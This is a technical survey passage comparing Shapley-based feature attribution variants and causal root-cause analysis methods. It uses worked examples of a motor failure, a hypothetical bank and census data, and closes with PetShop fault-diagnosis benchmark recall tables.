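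Oesterle and colleagues' own score, which uses interventions, is about 0.9 for the rare fault and 0.1 for the common one. They designed it to favor rare events, which suits an engineer who wants to know what changed. But the common fault is why the system usually has no working backup. If that fault were present 10% of the time instead of 80%, the system would fail 1% of the time instead of 8%. Their method also scores sets of variables, and in this failure only the two faults together get the full score of 1.

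### The usual cause and the cause of this failure

Suppose worn bearings caused 90 of a fleet's last 100 motor failures, and coolant leaks caused the other 10. A global ranking would correctly put bearings first for the fleet, but a mechanic who followed it would check the wrong part first on a motor with sound bearings and a coolant leak. A local score could correct this, because that motor's bearing readings are normal. It helps less when a motor has two faults and only one contributed to the failure.

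*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invented bank that checks the credit of male applicants and rejects everyone else outright. Alice and Bob both have bad credit, and the bank refuses both. Bob's credit caused his refusal, but Alice's gender caused hers, because the bank never looked at her credit.

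A predictor trained on the bank's decisions learns that the bank lends only to men with good credit. If half the applicants are men and half of each gender has good credit, the average chance of a loan is 25%. Alice, a woman with bad credit, has a zero chance. Her Shapley values divide the difference equally between gender and credit, at −12.5 percentage points each.

A simple counterfactual test does not identify the cause either. If Alice were a man, the bank would have checked her credit and refused the loan anyway. It would also have refused if her credit were good, because she is a woman. Urbaniak and colleagues get the intuitive answer, that her gender caused the refusal, by changing her gender while holding fixed the fact that she did not fail a credit check. She then gets the loan.

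Suppose instead that the bank checked credit first, and considered gender only for applicants who passed. It would lend to the same people, so the best predictor and all its Shapley values would stay the same. But the cause of Alice's refusal would now be her credit. To tell the two banks apart, an investigator would need to know which checks each carried out.

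## Can a different importance formula close the gap?

The two banks get the same Shapley values because the formula uses only a predictor and its data. Several newer versions also use causal knowledge. They still average what an input adds across orders of the inputs, but they change which orders they include or how they measure what the input adds.

### Two ways to leave an input out

The observational version of the score fits the unknown inputs to the known ones, and the interventional version does not. If x_S stands for the known values and X_U for the unknown inputs, the expected predictions are:

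- Observational: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_U) | X_S = x_S]
- Interventional: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_U)]

Janzing and colleagues compare the formulas on the predictor f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. In the data, the two inputs are always equal, both 0 half the time and both 1 the other half, so the average prediction is ½.

Suppose both inputs are 1. In the observational version, learning that x₂ is 1 implies that x₁ is 1 too, so the expected prediction rises from ½ to 1. If x₁ is already known, x₂ adds nothing. The unused input x₂ therefore scores the mean of ½ and 0, which is ¼, and x₁ also scores ¼. In the interventional version, x₁ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 after x₂ becomes known, so the expected prediction stays at ½ and x₂ scores zero.

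Janzing and colleagues favor the interventional version because they distinguish a real feature from the number fed to the program. Inside the program, the inputs affect the output but not each other, so the interventional formula gives the causal effect of the inputs on the prediction. An analyst can compute this effect without knowing how the real features affect one another, but it describes only the program.

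They also tested both versions on linear predictors, including some they trained on smartphone motion data. The interventional scores came closer to the right answer, which the paper defined as an input's weight times its distance from the mean. For a linear predictor, that is the interventional score, so the tests show how much the versions differ but not which one an analyst should want.

Under some conditions, changing a program's input does reveal a real cause. Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, studied the average change in a prediction when one input switches from 0 to 1 and the others keep their values. They proved that this change is nonzero for the direct causes of the outcome and zero for every other input, if:

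- the data include every relevant variable;
- no input is an effect of the outcome;
- variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it;
- the predictor has learned the probabilities in the data exactly.

The analyst has to know which inputs come before the outcome, but not how the inputs affect each other. For the motor, this means removing the alarms. The temperature alone is then the best predictor, and it is the only direct cause among the inputs, but the blocked filter still has zero importance.

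Hidden variables weaken the result. Cheng and colleagues give the example of ice cream sales, which predict drownings but do not cause them. If the data leave out the weather, raising the ice cream sales figure given to the predictor will raise the predicted number of drownings.

### The case for observational scores

The interventional version can produce impossible cases. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, where it can combine "never married" with "husband". A predictor has never been trained on such a person, so nothing in its training makes its output sensible. Two predictors with the same outputs for every real person would get the same observational scores, but they could get different interventional scores because their outputs differ for impossible people.

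Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on these data to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. Marital status had a higher interventional importance score than relationship, the field that contains "husband". The two fields had equal observational scores because they carry nearly the same information.

Someone who wants to know what information an input carries should therefore prefer the observational version. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, x₂ could replace x₁ without loss of accuracy. An engineer whose x₁ sensor had failed would want to know that, but couldn't learn it from x₂'s interventional score, which is zero. An auditor checking whether a program uses x₂ would need the interventional score, because it is zero when the program ignores x₂.

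Observational scores can also describe the outcome. If a predictor is as good as the data allow, its expected prediction given some inputs equals the expected outcome given those inputs. The scores then measure how informative each input is about the failure, whether or not the input causes it.

### Explaining a prediction with causal knowledge

**Asymmetric Shapley values** change the orders. Frye and colleagues replace the equal weight 1/M! with a weight w(R) for each order R, and the weights add up to 1:

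φ_i = Σ_R w(R) · ( v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R) )

The distal version gives weight only to orders in which known causes come before their effects. A cause then gets credit for all the information it carries about its effects, while an effect gets credit only for the information it adds. The analyst does not need a full causal graph, because two variables whose causal order is unknown can appear in either order.

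For the census predictor, Frye and colleagues put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight inputs, which leaves one in 495 of the possible input orders. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps to predict marital status, relationship, occupation and working hours, which the predictor relies on. Its asymmetric value was about 3 percentage points of the predictor's 85% accuracy. That is substantial, since always guessing the more common income group would be right 76% of the time.

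These values still use observational guesses, so they can credit a variable that only shares a hidden cause with another input. They can also change abruptly. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, show this with an outcome that occurs only when two independent inputs differ, like the pump casing that leaks when its halves come from different makers. Ordinary Shapley values give each input ¼. If the analyst declares that one input comes first, its score drops to 0 and the other's rises to ½, even though neither input affects the other.

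**Causal Shapley values**, which Heskes and colleagues propose instead, keep all the orders and change the value:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Here the intervention takes place in the real world, so setting the known inputs also changes the other inputs they affect. The score measures how the prediction would change on average if someone set a feature to its present value.

For the worn pump, the predictor is 0.2 × wear + leakage, wear is 5, leakage is 4, and each unit of wear causes 0.8 units of leakage on average. If wear comes first, setting it to 5 adds 1 unit to the prediction directly and 4 through leakage, and leakage then adds nothing. If leakage comes first, setting it to 4 adds 4 units, because making a pump leak does not wear it out, and wear then adds 1. Averaged over the two orders, wear gets 3 units (1 direct and 2 indirect) and leakage gets 2. The interventional version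 counted only the direct unit for wear.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the practical difference with bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. They chose two days in 2012, October 10 and December 3, when the temperature was about 13 °C and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. The interventional scores were nearly the same for both days and attributed the predictions to temperature. But 13 °C is cool for October and warm for December. The causal scores attributed the predictions to both season and temperature, so the two days got different explanations.

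The causal and observational versions also differ when a variable the model uses causes one it doesn't use. Suppose a model predicts hotel occupancy from the season alone. The observational version would give temperature some credit because it is correlated with the season. The causal version would give it none because heating the air does not change the season.

The software package in *shapr* (2025) computes several of these scores, including observational, asymmetric and causal values, but the user has to supply at least a partial causal order. For causal values, the user must also state whether a hidden common cause explains the correlations within each group of unordered inputs.

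**Causal SHAP** learns the graph from the data instead. Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, use the Peter-Clark algorithm, which starts with a link between every pair of variables. It removes a link if the two variables become independent once some of the others are known, and then works out the direction of as many remaining links as it can. A second algorithm estimates W_i, the total effect of each input on the outcome, by averaging over the graphs that are still possible. Ng and colleagues multiply each input's causal Shapley value by

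γ_i = |W_i| / Σ_j |W_j|

and rescale the results so that they again add up to the difference between the prediction and its average.

In one simulation, smoking and stress both raise the risk of lung cancer and lead people to drink coffee, which has no effect on the risk. The benchmark was SHAP applied to a predictor that received only smoking and stress as inputs.

| Input | Benchmark | Kernel SHAP | Causal SHAP |
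|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking | 5.22 | 3.24 | 5.35 |
| Stress | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Coffee | none | 1.95 | 0 |

Kernel SHAP is a standard way of estimating SHAP scores for any predictor. Its root-mean-square error for the two causes was 1.40, against 0.09 for Causal SHAP. (The figures that Ng and colleagues print under this name, 3.92 and 0.017, are sums of squared errors.)

In a second simulation, diet and sleep affect heart risk through body mass index, which also affects mental health. Causal SHAP correctly assigned zero importance to mental health, but it assigned 2.24 to sleep, below the benchmark of 3.64.

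The algorithm can work out the direction of the arrows in the lung cancer example because smoking and stress are independent but become associated among people who drink the same amount of coffee. The motor's chain has no such pattern, so the algorithm would leave all its links without a direction. In one of the graphs that remain possible, the alarms cause the lost output, so the alarms could get credit again.

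Ng and colleagues also used records of irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer, for which nobody knows the true graph. They gave a predictor its inputs one at a time, starting with those ranked most important, and measured how well it could tell patients with the disease from those without. Causal SHAP scored 0.8594 on the first data set, and its best rival 0.8589. On the second, the scores were 0.6271 and 0.6263. Results varied between runs by about 0.02, so these differences are too small to matter. The test also favors inputs that predict well, so a symptom would do well on it even though it doesn't cause the disease.

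### Scoring the outcome itself

**Do-Shapley values** replace the prediction with the outcome. Jung and colleagues introduced them in 2022, and Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, developed a more practical way to compute them. The value is

v(S) = E[ Y | do(X_S = x_S) ]

Parafita and colleagues compare the causal version with the older ones using an employee's salary, which depends on age, education and seniority. Suppose only education is known. The interventional version draws age and seniority from the records without regard to education. The observational version adjusts both to fit the employee's education, even though education can't change a person's age. The causal version models an intervention on education, which changes seniority but not age.

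A variable that does not affect the outcome, directly or indirectly, always has a do-Shapley value of zero, so symptoms, suppressors and variables that only share a cause with the failure get no credit. The score is meant to show how much setting each variable to its present value changes the expected outcome. In an example from *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (Witter, Parafita and colleagues, 2026), a result might be that prescribing prednisone lowered a patient's pain by two points.

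To use the formula, the analyst needs a causal graph and data that determine the effect of every intervention in the formula. A hidden confounder can make those effects impossible to work out. In the subscription example, customers' hidden need for the product affected both their discounts and their renewals, so nobody could calculate the discount's score from the records without further assumptions. Witter and colleagues made it easier to check whether the data are sufficient. They proved that if the data determine the effect of setting each variable alone, they also determine the effect of setting any combination. With 20 variables, the analyst checks 20 interventions instead of more than a million.

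**cc-Shapley values** are for someone who wants to keep useful symptoms. Martin and Haufe object that do-Shapley gives zero to both breakfast and blood glucose in their diabetes example, because neither causes diabetes. That is the right answer about causes, but a doctor also wants to know that glucose is informative. Their own score intervenes on the other inputs, which they call the context, and only observes the input it scores. Input j adds

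E[ Y | X_j, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ]

to a context S, and the score averages this over all contexts with Shapley's usual weights. Setting glucose from outside breaks its link with breakfast, so breakfast scores zero. Glucose keeps the same score that it had in the observational version. As a result, the scores no longer have to add up to anything in particular.

Martin and Haufe tested the idea on 3,000 random linear causal models, each with eight inputs. They compared one input's weight when it was the only predictor with its weight when a second input was also present. When the second input was almost purely a common effect, observing it usually changed the weight a lot, while setting its value left the weight about the same. They show this result in plots and give no overall error rate.

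The second test used real measurements of eight proteins, with the amount of the protein PKA as the outcome. By itself, a high level of the protein PKC predicted slightly more PKA. PKC's ordinary Shapley values were mixed or negative, while its cc-Shapley values stayed slightly positive. Both tests indicate that the method removes the false associations it was designed to remove, but neither shows whether it finds causes. Each also needed a causal graph, which an algorithm learned in the first test and earlier research supplied in the second.

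### The motor under seven formulas

The table applies each formula to the motor failure in which the filter, temperature, lost output and alarms are all at 3. The Causal SHAP row assumes that the algorithm found the correct graph.

| Version | What it scores | Filter | Temperature | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | Prediction | 0 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Observational | Prediction | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.92 |
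| Asymmetric, causes first | Prediction | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Causal | Prediction | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Causal SHAP | Prediction, reweighted by effects on the outcome | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| do-Shapley | Outcome | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| cc-Shapley | Outcome | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.92 |

Causal Shapley values still give the alarms 0.8, because setting off the alarms would change the prediction. cc-Shapley values give them 0.92, because the alarms are informative about the outcome. Only asymmetric values single out the blocked filter. Causal SHAP and do-Shapley agree exactly.

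These three formulas give different results for another failure. Suppose the filter is normal, the temperature is only 0.1 above normal, and an unrelated fault has reduced the output and raised the alarms to 3. The predictor returns 2.42. Asymmetric values assign 2.32 of this to the alarms. Causal SHAP cannot assign anything to the alarms, but its scores must add up to 2.42, so it assigns the whole amount to the nearly normal temperature. Do-Shapley assigns 0.1 to the temperature and nothing to the other two variables, which is correct because the measured variables barely contributed to this failure.

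Of the seven, only do-Shapley values measure the variables' effects on the outcome, but they do not locate the root cause of the first failure. Setting either the filter or the temperature to 3 produces the same expected loss, so the two variables get equal credit, even though the problem began in the filter. To separate them, an analyst can apply Shapley's rule to the noise terms instead of the variables.

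## How does a causal model trace one failure to its source?

Dividing the credit among noise terms is one of several ways to find the source of a particular failure. All of them depend on some idea of what makes one event cause another. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, separates general claims, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, from claims of actual causation, which concern a single event. Whether faulty brakes caused a particular car accident and why a particular motor failed are both questions of actual causation.

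### The but-for test and its repair

Under the but-for test that lawyers use, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. In the failure where the motor's filter, temperature and lost output were all at 3, the blocked filter passes the test because a clean filter would have left the output normal.

The test fails when two causes are each sufficient. In one of Halpern's examples, lightning strikes a tree in a dry forest and an arsonist drops a lit match. Either would have burned the forest down without the other, so neither passes the test. The test also fails when one cause takes effect before another can. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so Suzy's throw doesn't pass either.

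Halpern and Pearl proposed a repair in 2001. An event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- The event passes the but-for test, either in the actual situation or in a permitted variation of it.
- No smaller part of the event would be enough, so nobody can name "dropping a cigarette and sneezing" as the cause of a fire.

It is difficult to choose which variations to permit. The 2001 version lets an investigator give other variables values they did not actually have, within limits. If there had been no match, the fire would have depended on the lightning, so the lightning is a cause, and the same argument works for the match. But this version counts too many things as causes. Suppose A loads B's gun and B does not shoot, while C loads and shoots another gun and kills a prisoner. The 2001 version counts A's loading of the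 gun as a cause of the death, because the loading would have mattered if B had fired and C had not.

Halpern's 2015 version lets the investigator hold variables fixed only at the values they actually had. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, and if that fact is held fixed, the bottle would have survived if Suzy had not thrown. Suzy's throw is therefore a cause. Billy's throw is not, because the outcome does not depend on it, whichever facts are held fixed. Holding facts fixed in the same way identified gender as the cause of Alice's refusal at the invented bank. Under the 2015 version, the lightning and the match together are the cause of the forest fire, and each is part of that cause.

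Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any one definition is right, and defends this one as useful. What counts as a cause under this definition depends on which variables the model contains. If a model records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable. An engineer who finds two faults that could each have stopped a pump has the same problem, unless the records show what happened between the faults and the failure, such as which fault took effect first.

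### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions are all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turn the answer into a number, the degree of responsibility:

1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on the event. An event that is not a cause has degree 0.

Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five voters would have to switch sides before any one of the remaining votes could change the result, so k is 5 and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each vote in the majority is decisive, so k is 0 and each of those six voters has a degree of responsibility of 1.

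These numbers add up to 11/6 in the 11–0 election and 6 in the 6–5 election, so they are not shares of a fixed total. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out that they do not act like probabilities either. Shapley's rule would divide a total of 1, giving each voter 1/11 in the first election and each majority voter 1/6 in the second.

Chockler and Halpern suggest using the degree of responsibility to measure how well a system tolerates faults. If three servers are running and any one can keep a website up, each has degree of responsibility 1/3 for the site being up, and the site stays up if any two fail. A component with degree 1 is a single point of failure.

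They also distinguish responsibility from blame, which depends on what a person knew before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0. If each thinks all ten are equally likely to have the live bullet, each has degree of blame 1/10.

The motor's filter and temperature are both actual causes of the failure, each with degree of responsibility 1, because resetting either would have restored the output. To locate the root cause, an engineer also needs to know where the chain of causes began.

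### Walking back along the graph

A simple way to find the source of a failure is to start at the failure and follow the arrows of the causal graph backward, from each abnormal variable to its direct causes. The search ends at an abnormal variable whose direct causes are all normal. Hardt and colleagues describe an early example, CauseInfer (2014), which its developers tested by creating faults on a system of five machines.

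An analyst can use a z-score to decide whether a reading is abnormal. The z-score is how many standard deviations the reading is from its usual mean. The filter has a standard deviation of 1, the temperature √2 and the lost output √3. When all three are at 3, their z-scores are 3, 2.12 and 1.73. If the cut-off is 1.5, all three are abnormal, and the walk leads from the lost output to the temperature to the filter.

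The result can depend on the cut-off. *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with the same equations as the filter and the temperature. The filter is at 2 and the temperature's noise term is 1, so the temperature is 3. The z-scores are 2 for the filter and 2.12 for the temperature. With a cut-off of 2.1, the walk would stop at the temperature, although two of its three units came from the filter.

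Choosing the variable with the highest z-score would give the same wrong answer. Janzing and colleagues proved that an outlier is unlikely to cause a much stronger one. They measured an outlier's strength with a score, the negative logarithm of the probability of a reading at least that extreme. When a cause scores at least c, the chance that its effect scores at least c + 3 is at most e⁻³, or about 5%. But small increases from cause to effect, like the one in this example, are common.

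They recommend judging each reading by how surprising it is given its direct causes. A temperature of 3 is unusual in general, but when the filter is at 2, readings that high occur about 16% of the time.

### Testing whether a mechanism has changed

A variable's mechanism is the process that produces it from its direct causes. In statistical terms, it is the variable's distribution given those causes. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Inference-Based Root Cause Analysis for Online Service Systems with Intervention Recognition*, treat a fault as an intervention that nobody intended. They proved that a fault has acted directly on a variable V if and only if

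P_fault(V | direct causes of V) ≠ P_normal(V | direct causes of V)

The proof assumes that the graph has no cycles, that no hidden variable affects more than one measured variable, and that every intervention visibly changes the mechanism it acts on. Under these assumptions, finding the fault requires knowledge of interventions but not of counterfactuals.

Li and colleagues' method, CIRCA, first builds a causal graph from the structure of a computer system. They sort the system's measurements into four groups: traffic, resource use, delay and errors. Within each service, they assume that traffic affects the other three groups, and that resource use and delay also affect errors. When one service calls another, the caller's traffic affects the traffic of the service it calls, but delay passes in the opposite direction because the caller has to wait for an answer. A map of which service calls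 which is therefore not yet a causal graph. The arrow from resource use to delay is partly a practical choice. Li and colleagues prefer to name resource use as the cause because an operator can act on it by adding capacity.

Operators try to end a failure quickly, so they seldom collect enough data during it to compare two full distributions. CIRCA checks individual readings instead. For each variable, it fits a regression on normal data that predicts the variable from its direct causes. Each reading v during the failure then gets the score

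a = |(v − v̂) − μ| / σ

where v̂ is the predicted value, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the regression's errors on normal data. The variable's score is its largest a during the failure. When the motor's readings are all 3, the filter scores 3 and the temperature, output and alarms all score 0.

The regressions can fail when readings are far outside the normal range. Li and colleagues show this with an Oracle database, whose number of active sessions is related to how often it has to wait for its log file. During one failure the waits rose above 1,000. The normal records contained nothing comparable, so they couldn't be used to predict the number of active sessions.

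Suppose the motor's readings are 4 for the filter and 10 each for the temperature, output and alarms. The regression was fitted to normal records, which contain only mild blockages, and gave T = B. It therefore predicts a temperature of 4, so the temperature scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the filter scores 4. But the filter may still be the only cause, if a severe blockage heats the motor more than this straight line predicts.

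CIRCA adjusts for this possibility. If a variable scores at least 3, CIRCA adds the highest score among its direct effects, skipping any effect that scores below 3 and using the effects further down instead. The filter's score becomes 4 + 6 = 10, while the temperature's stays at 6 because the output and alarms score 0. The filter now ranks first. This rule favors causes over their effects, which is reasonable but could be wrong if the temperature had a fault of its own.

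### Attributing a change over time

Sometimes the problem is gradual, such as machines wearing out faster this year than last. Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, compare data from two periods. Their method starts with all the mechanisms from the old period, replaces them one at a time with the new ones, and records how much each replacement changes the outcome. They use Shapley's rule to divide the total change among the mechanisms.

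Suppose a machine used to run for 10 hours a week and wear by 2 units an hour. Now it runs for 15 hours and wears by 4 units an hour, so its weekly wear has risen from 20 units to 60. Replacing the old hours with the new ones first adds 10 units, and then replacing the wear rate adds 30. In the other order, each replacement adds 20. Averaged over the two orders, the longer hours account for 15 of the 40 extra units and the higher wear rate for 25.

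Two samples always differ slightly by chance, so part of the difference could be attributed to a mechanism that stayed the same. To prevent this, Budhathoki and colleagues label each record with its period and test whether the label is still related to a variable once that variable's direct causes are known. If it is not, they treat the variable's mechanism as unchanged and attribute none of the difference to it.

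They applied the method to 30,718 records from the 1994 US census to explain why more men than women earned over $50,000. The two samples were men and women instead of two periods. In their graph, education affects occupation, and both affect income. Nearly all the gap came from the mechanism for occupation, meaning that men and women with the same education had different jobs. The result does not explain why their jobs differed, and it depends on a graph with only three variables.

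In *A Unified Approach to Interpretable Causal Root Cause Attribution*, Zhou, Janzing and colleagues (2026) applied the method to sales data from a large online store. Comparisons between consecutive months, each with about 30 daily records, were often unstable, so they compared whole years instead. They also object to averaging over all orders when the causal graph allows only one. In the wear example, the hours come before the wear in the graph, so using only that order would attribute 10 units to the hours and 30 to the wear rate. Budhathoki and colleagues assume that each mechanism can change without the others, in which case there is no reason to prefer either order.

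A single breakdown is harder to analyze this way because it may provide only one abnormal reading of each variable. *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge* (Orchard, Okati and colleagues, 2025) calls this a severe limitation for most methods that look for a changed mechanism.

### Dividing the failure among the noise terms

With a full structural causal model, one set of readings is enough to calculate where a disturbance entered. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, published a method for this that they had first described with Janzing in 2019, and applied it to extreme river flows. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Explanation of Outliers under Noisy Mechanisms*, restate its steps:

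1. Fit an equation for each variable to data from normal operation.
2. Recover each noise term in the failure by subtracting the value that the equation predicts from the actual reading.
3. Substitute the equations into one another until the outcome depends only on noise terms.
4. Use Shapley's rule to divide the outcome's outlier score among the noise terms.

For the motor, substituting the equations gives

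Y = N_B + N_T + N_Y

The alarms don't enter the calculation because they have no effect on the output. When the readings are all 3, N_B is 3, and N_T and N_Y are 0. If we divide the lost output itself among the noise terms, each term's Shapley value equals the term's own value, because the equation is a simple sum. The filter therefore gets 3, and the temperature and the output get 0. The filter is the root cause, and the temperature only passed the problem on. Do-Shapley values had split the credit equally between the filter and the temperature.

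The method also works when the source is not among the measured causes. In the motor's other failure, the filter was normal, the temperature was 0.1 above normal, and an unrelated fault reduced the output. If the lost output was 3, the noise terms for the filter, temperature and lost output are 0, 0.1 and 2.9. An engineer would learn that something acted directly on the output, but not what it was.

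The published method divides an outlier score instead of the lost output, so that it can compare failures measured in different units. One version of the score is

S(y) = −log P(|Y − mean of Y| ≥ |y − mean of Y|)

A loss at least as far from normal as 3 has a probability of about 8.3%, which gives a score of 2.49. Once all the noise terms are known, a loss this extreme is certain, so the logarithm of its probability rises from −2.49 to 0. Shapley's rule divides this rise among the noise terms.

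| Noise term | Value in the failure | Share of the lost output | Share of the outlier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter, N_B | 3 | 3 | 3.47 |
| Temperature, N_T | 0 | 0 | −0.49 |
| Output, N_Y | 0 | 0 | −0.49 |

The negative shares are correct. Before the filter's noise term is known, learning that N_T is 0 makes such a large loss less likely, because it rules out one way the loss could have happened. Janzing and colleagues point out that a noise term can also have a negative share because a more ordinary value of that term would have made the outlier even stronger. That explanation does not apply here, since 0 is already the most ordinary value N_T can have, but the filter ranks first by either measure.

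Nguyen and colleagues extend the method to faults in the links between variables. For example, a router fault might slow the connection between two servers that both work normally. In the motor, a filter reading of 1 and a temperature of 3 could mean that the temperature has a noise term of 2, or that each unit of blockage now causes three units of heat. One pair of readings can't distinguish these explanations, so Nguyen and colleagues re-estimate the strength of each link from a batch of abnormal readings and compare it with the normal strength.

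Their version also replaces Shapley's rule, which is slow in large systems because the number of combinations of noise terms doubles with each term added. The replacement gradually moves all the noise terms from normal values to their values in the failure and adds up each one's effect along the way. The number of steps does not have to grow with the size of the system.

### Why estimated counterfactuals fail in extreme cases

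Recovering noise terms works perfectly in the motor example because the equations are known to be right. In practice, an analyst estimates the equations from normal data and then applies them to a failure, which is by definition unusual. Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of the paper by Orchard and colleagues, call this ill-posed because it relies on the regressions where little data supports them.

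The method can name the wrong root cause if the fitted equation is wrong. Suppose the motor with a filter reading of 4 and a temperature of 10 has only one fault, a severely blocked filter, which heated it to 10. The true value of N_T is then 0, and a clean filter would have prevented the whole loss. But the fitted equation, T = B, predicts a temperature of only 4, so the analyst calculates an N_T of 6. The method then attributes 4 units of the loss to the filter and 6 to the temperature, so it names temperature as the root cause instead of the filter and predicts that a clean filter would have left a loss of 6.

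This can happen even if the equation fits every mild blockage perfectly, because it may still be wrong about a severe one. The analyst uses the equation at the abnormal blockage of 4 to recover the noise, then at the normal blockage of 0 to work out the effect of the repair. Only the first use causes the error.

### Requiring both an anomaly and a fix

Nagalapatti, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Root Cause Diagnosis Using In-Distribution Interventions*, designed a method called IDI that avoids using the equations at abnormal values. A root cause has to meet two conditions:

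- **Anomaly:** the variable is abnormal, and its direct causes are not.
- **Fix:** if the variable had taken a usual value, the outcome would have been normal.

A variable meets the anomaly condition if a walk back along the graph would end there. The fix condition is a but-for test that rules out abnormal variables that hardly affect the outcome. In one of their examples, the outcome equals x₂ + 0.01·x₄, and faults have made both x₁ and x₄ abnormal. The variable x₂ is abnormal only because x₁ affects it, so it fails the anomaly condition. Resetting x₄ would barely change the outcome, so x₄ fails the fix condition. That leaves x₁ as the root cause.

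IDI differs from the counterfactual method in how it tests the fix. Let f̂ be the fitted equation for a variable that the suspected root cause directly affects. Let x be the abnormal value of the suspected cause, x_fix a normal value, and y the affected variable's reading in the failure. The two estimates of what the repair would do to that variable are:

- Counterfactual: f̂(x_fix) + (y − f̂(x))
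- IDI: f̂(x_fix) + a noise value drawn at random from normal operation

The counterfactual estimate uses f̂(x), the prediction at the abnormal value, whereas IDI uses only f̂(x_fix), the prediction at a value within the range of the training data. IDI then repeats this step down the graph until it reaches the outcome.

For the motor with readings of 4 and 10, the z-scores of the filter, temperature and output are 4, 7.07 and 5.77. With a cut-off of 3, all three are abnormal, but only the filter meets the anomaly condition. IDI then sets the filter to a normal value such as 0 and draws normal noise for the temperature and output. The estimated loss is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.41, and would almost never reach the abnormal level of 5.2 units, so the filter passes both tests.

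However, this approach discards the information that the day's readings contain about the other noise terms. If those terms usually vary a lot, IDI's estimate is imprecise even with perfect equations. Nagalapatti and colleagues derived upper limits on both errors for chains of variables with added noise. The limit on the counterfactual error rises with the difference between normal and abnormal data, while the limit on IDI's error instead includes the ordinary variation of the noise terms.

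They also compared the errors in a simulation where three variables affect a fourth. They fitted the fourth variable's equation on 25 to 1,000 normal records, then created faults by setting one of the three causes to between 3 and 10 standard deviations above normal. When the true equation was linear and the noise was small, counterfactual estimates were accurate. When the equation was nonlinear, the estimates had large errors because the fitted neural network was unreliable outside the normal range. Counterfactuals did slightly better than IDI when the noise was very large.

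If two faults are each sufficient to cause the failure, like the lightning and the match, repairing only one does not restore the outcome, so neither fault meets the fix condition. IDI therefore also tests repairs of several variables together. It uses Shapley's rule to divide the resulting improvement among the variables that met the anomaly condition.

This works only if no path to the outcome contains more than one root cause. Suppose the motor's cooling fan has also broken, adding 6 units to the temperature. The readings are again 4 for the filter and 10 for the temperature and output, but now the fitted equation is right and N_T really is 6. The temperature fails IDI's anomaly condition because the filter is abnormal too. IDI also replaces the 6 with normal noise when it tests the filter, so it wrongly predicts that cleaning the filter will be enough.

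| Loss after cleaning the filter | Filter is the only fault | Filter and fan are both faulty |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 6 |
| Counterfactual estimate | 6 | 6 |
| IDI's average estimate | 0 | 0 |

Each method is right in one case and wrong in the other. The readings and the normal records are identical in both cases, so the analyst cannot use them to tell which estimate to trust. A mechanic could find out by cleaning the filter and running the motor again.

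## Which methods find the fault when the fault is known?

A trial repair can settle a single case. To compare diagnosis methods over many cases, researchers plant known faults in a working system and count how often each method finds them. The usual measure is top-k recall, the share of test failures in which the true root cause is among a method's first k suggestions.

### The PetShop faults

The PetShop data set of Hardt and colleagues comes from a demonstration website where simulated customers search for and adopt pets. The website has 41 components, including databases, queues and microservices (small programs that each do one job). For every five minutes, the data include each component's number of requests, latency (how long it took to answer) and availability (the share of requests that did not end in an error).

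Hardt and colleagues planted 68 faults in five of the components. One kind of fault delayed searches for rabbits by between half a second and two seconds. Another sent requests about kittens to a database table that did not exist. Each fault made the page that customers see slower or less reliable, and its only root cause was the component where the researchers had planted it.

Three of the six methods compared received the causal graph: the walk back along the graph, CIRCA, and the counterfactual method that divides a failure among the noise terms. The other three had no graph. RCD looks for changed mechanisms and learns the parts of the graph it needs from the data. ε-Diagnosis tests whether a component's readings changed when the failure began. The correlation method discards every component with normal readings, then ranks the rest by the strength of the evidence that their readings moved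 with those of the customers' page during the failure.

The table gives top-3 recall for light, heavy and varying traffic. The last two rows combine all 68 faults.

| Traffic and type of failure | Graph walk | CIRCA | Counterfactual | ε-Diagnosis | RCD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light, latency | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Light, availability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
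| Heavy, latency | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.79 |
| Heavy, availability | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
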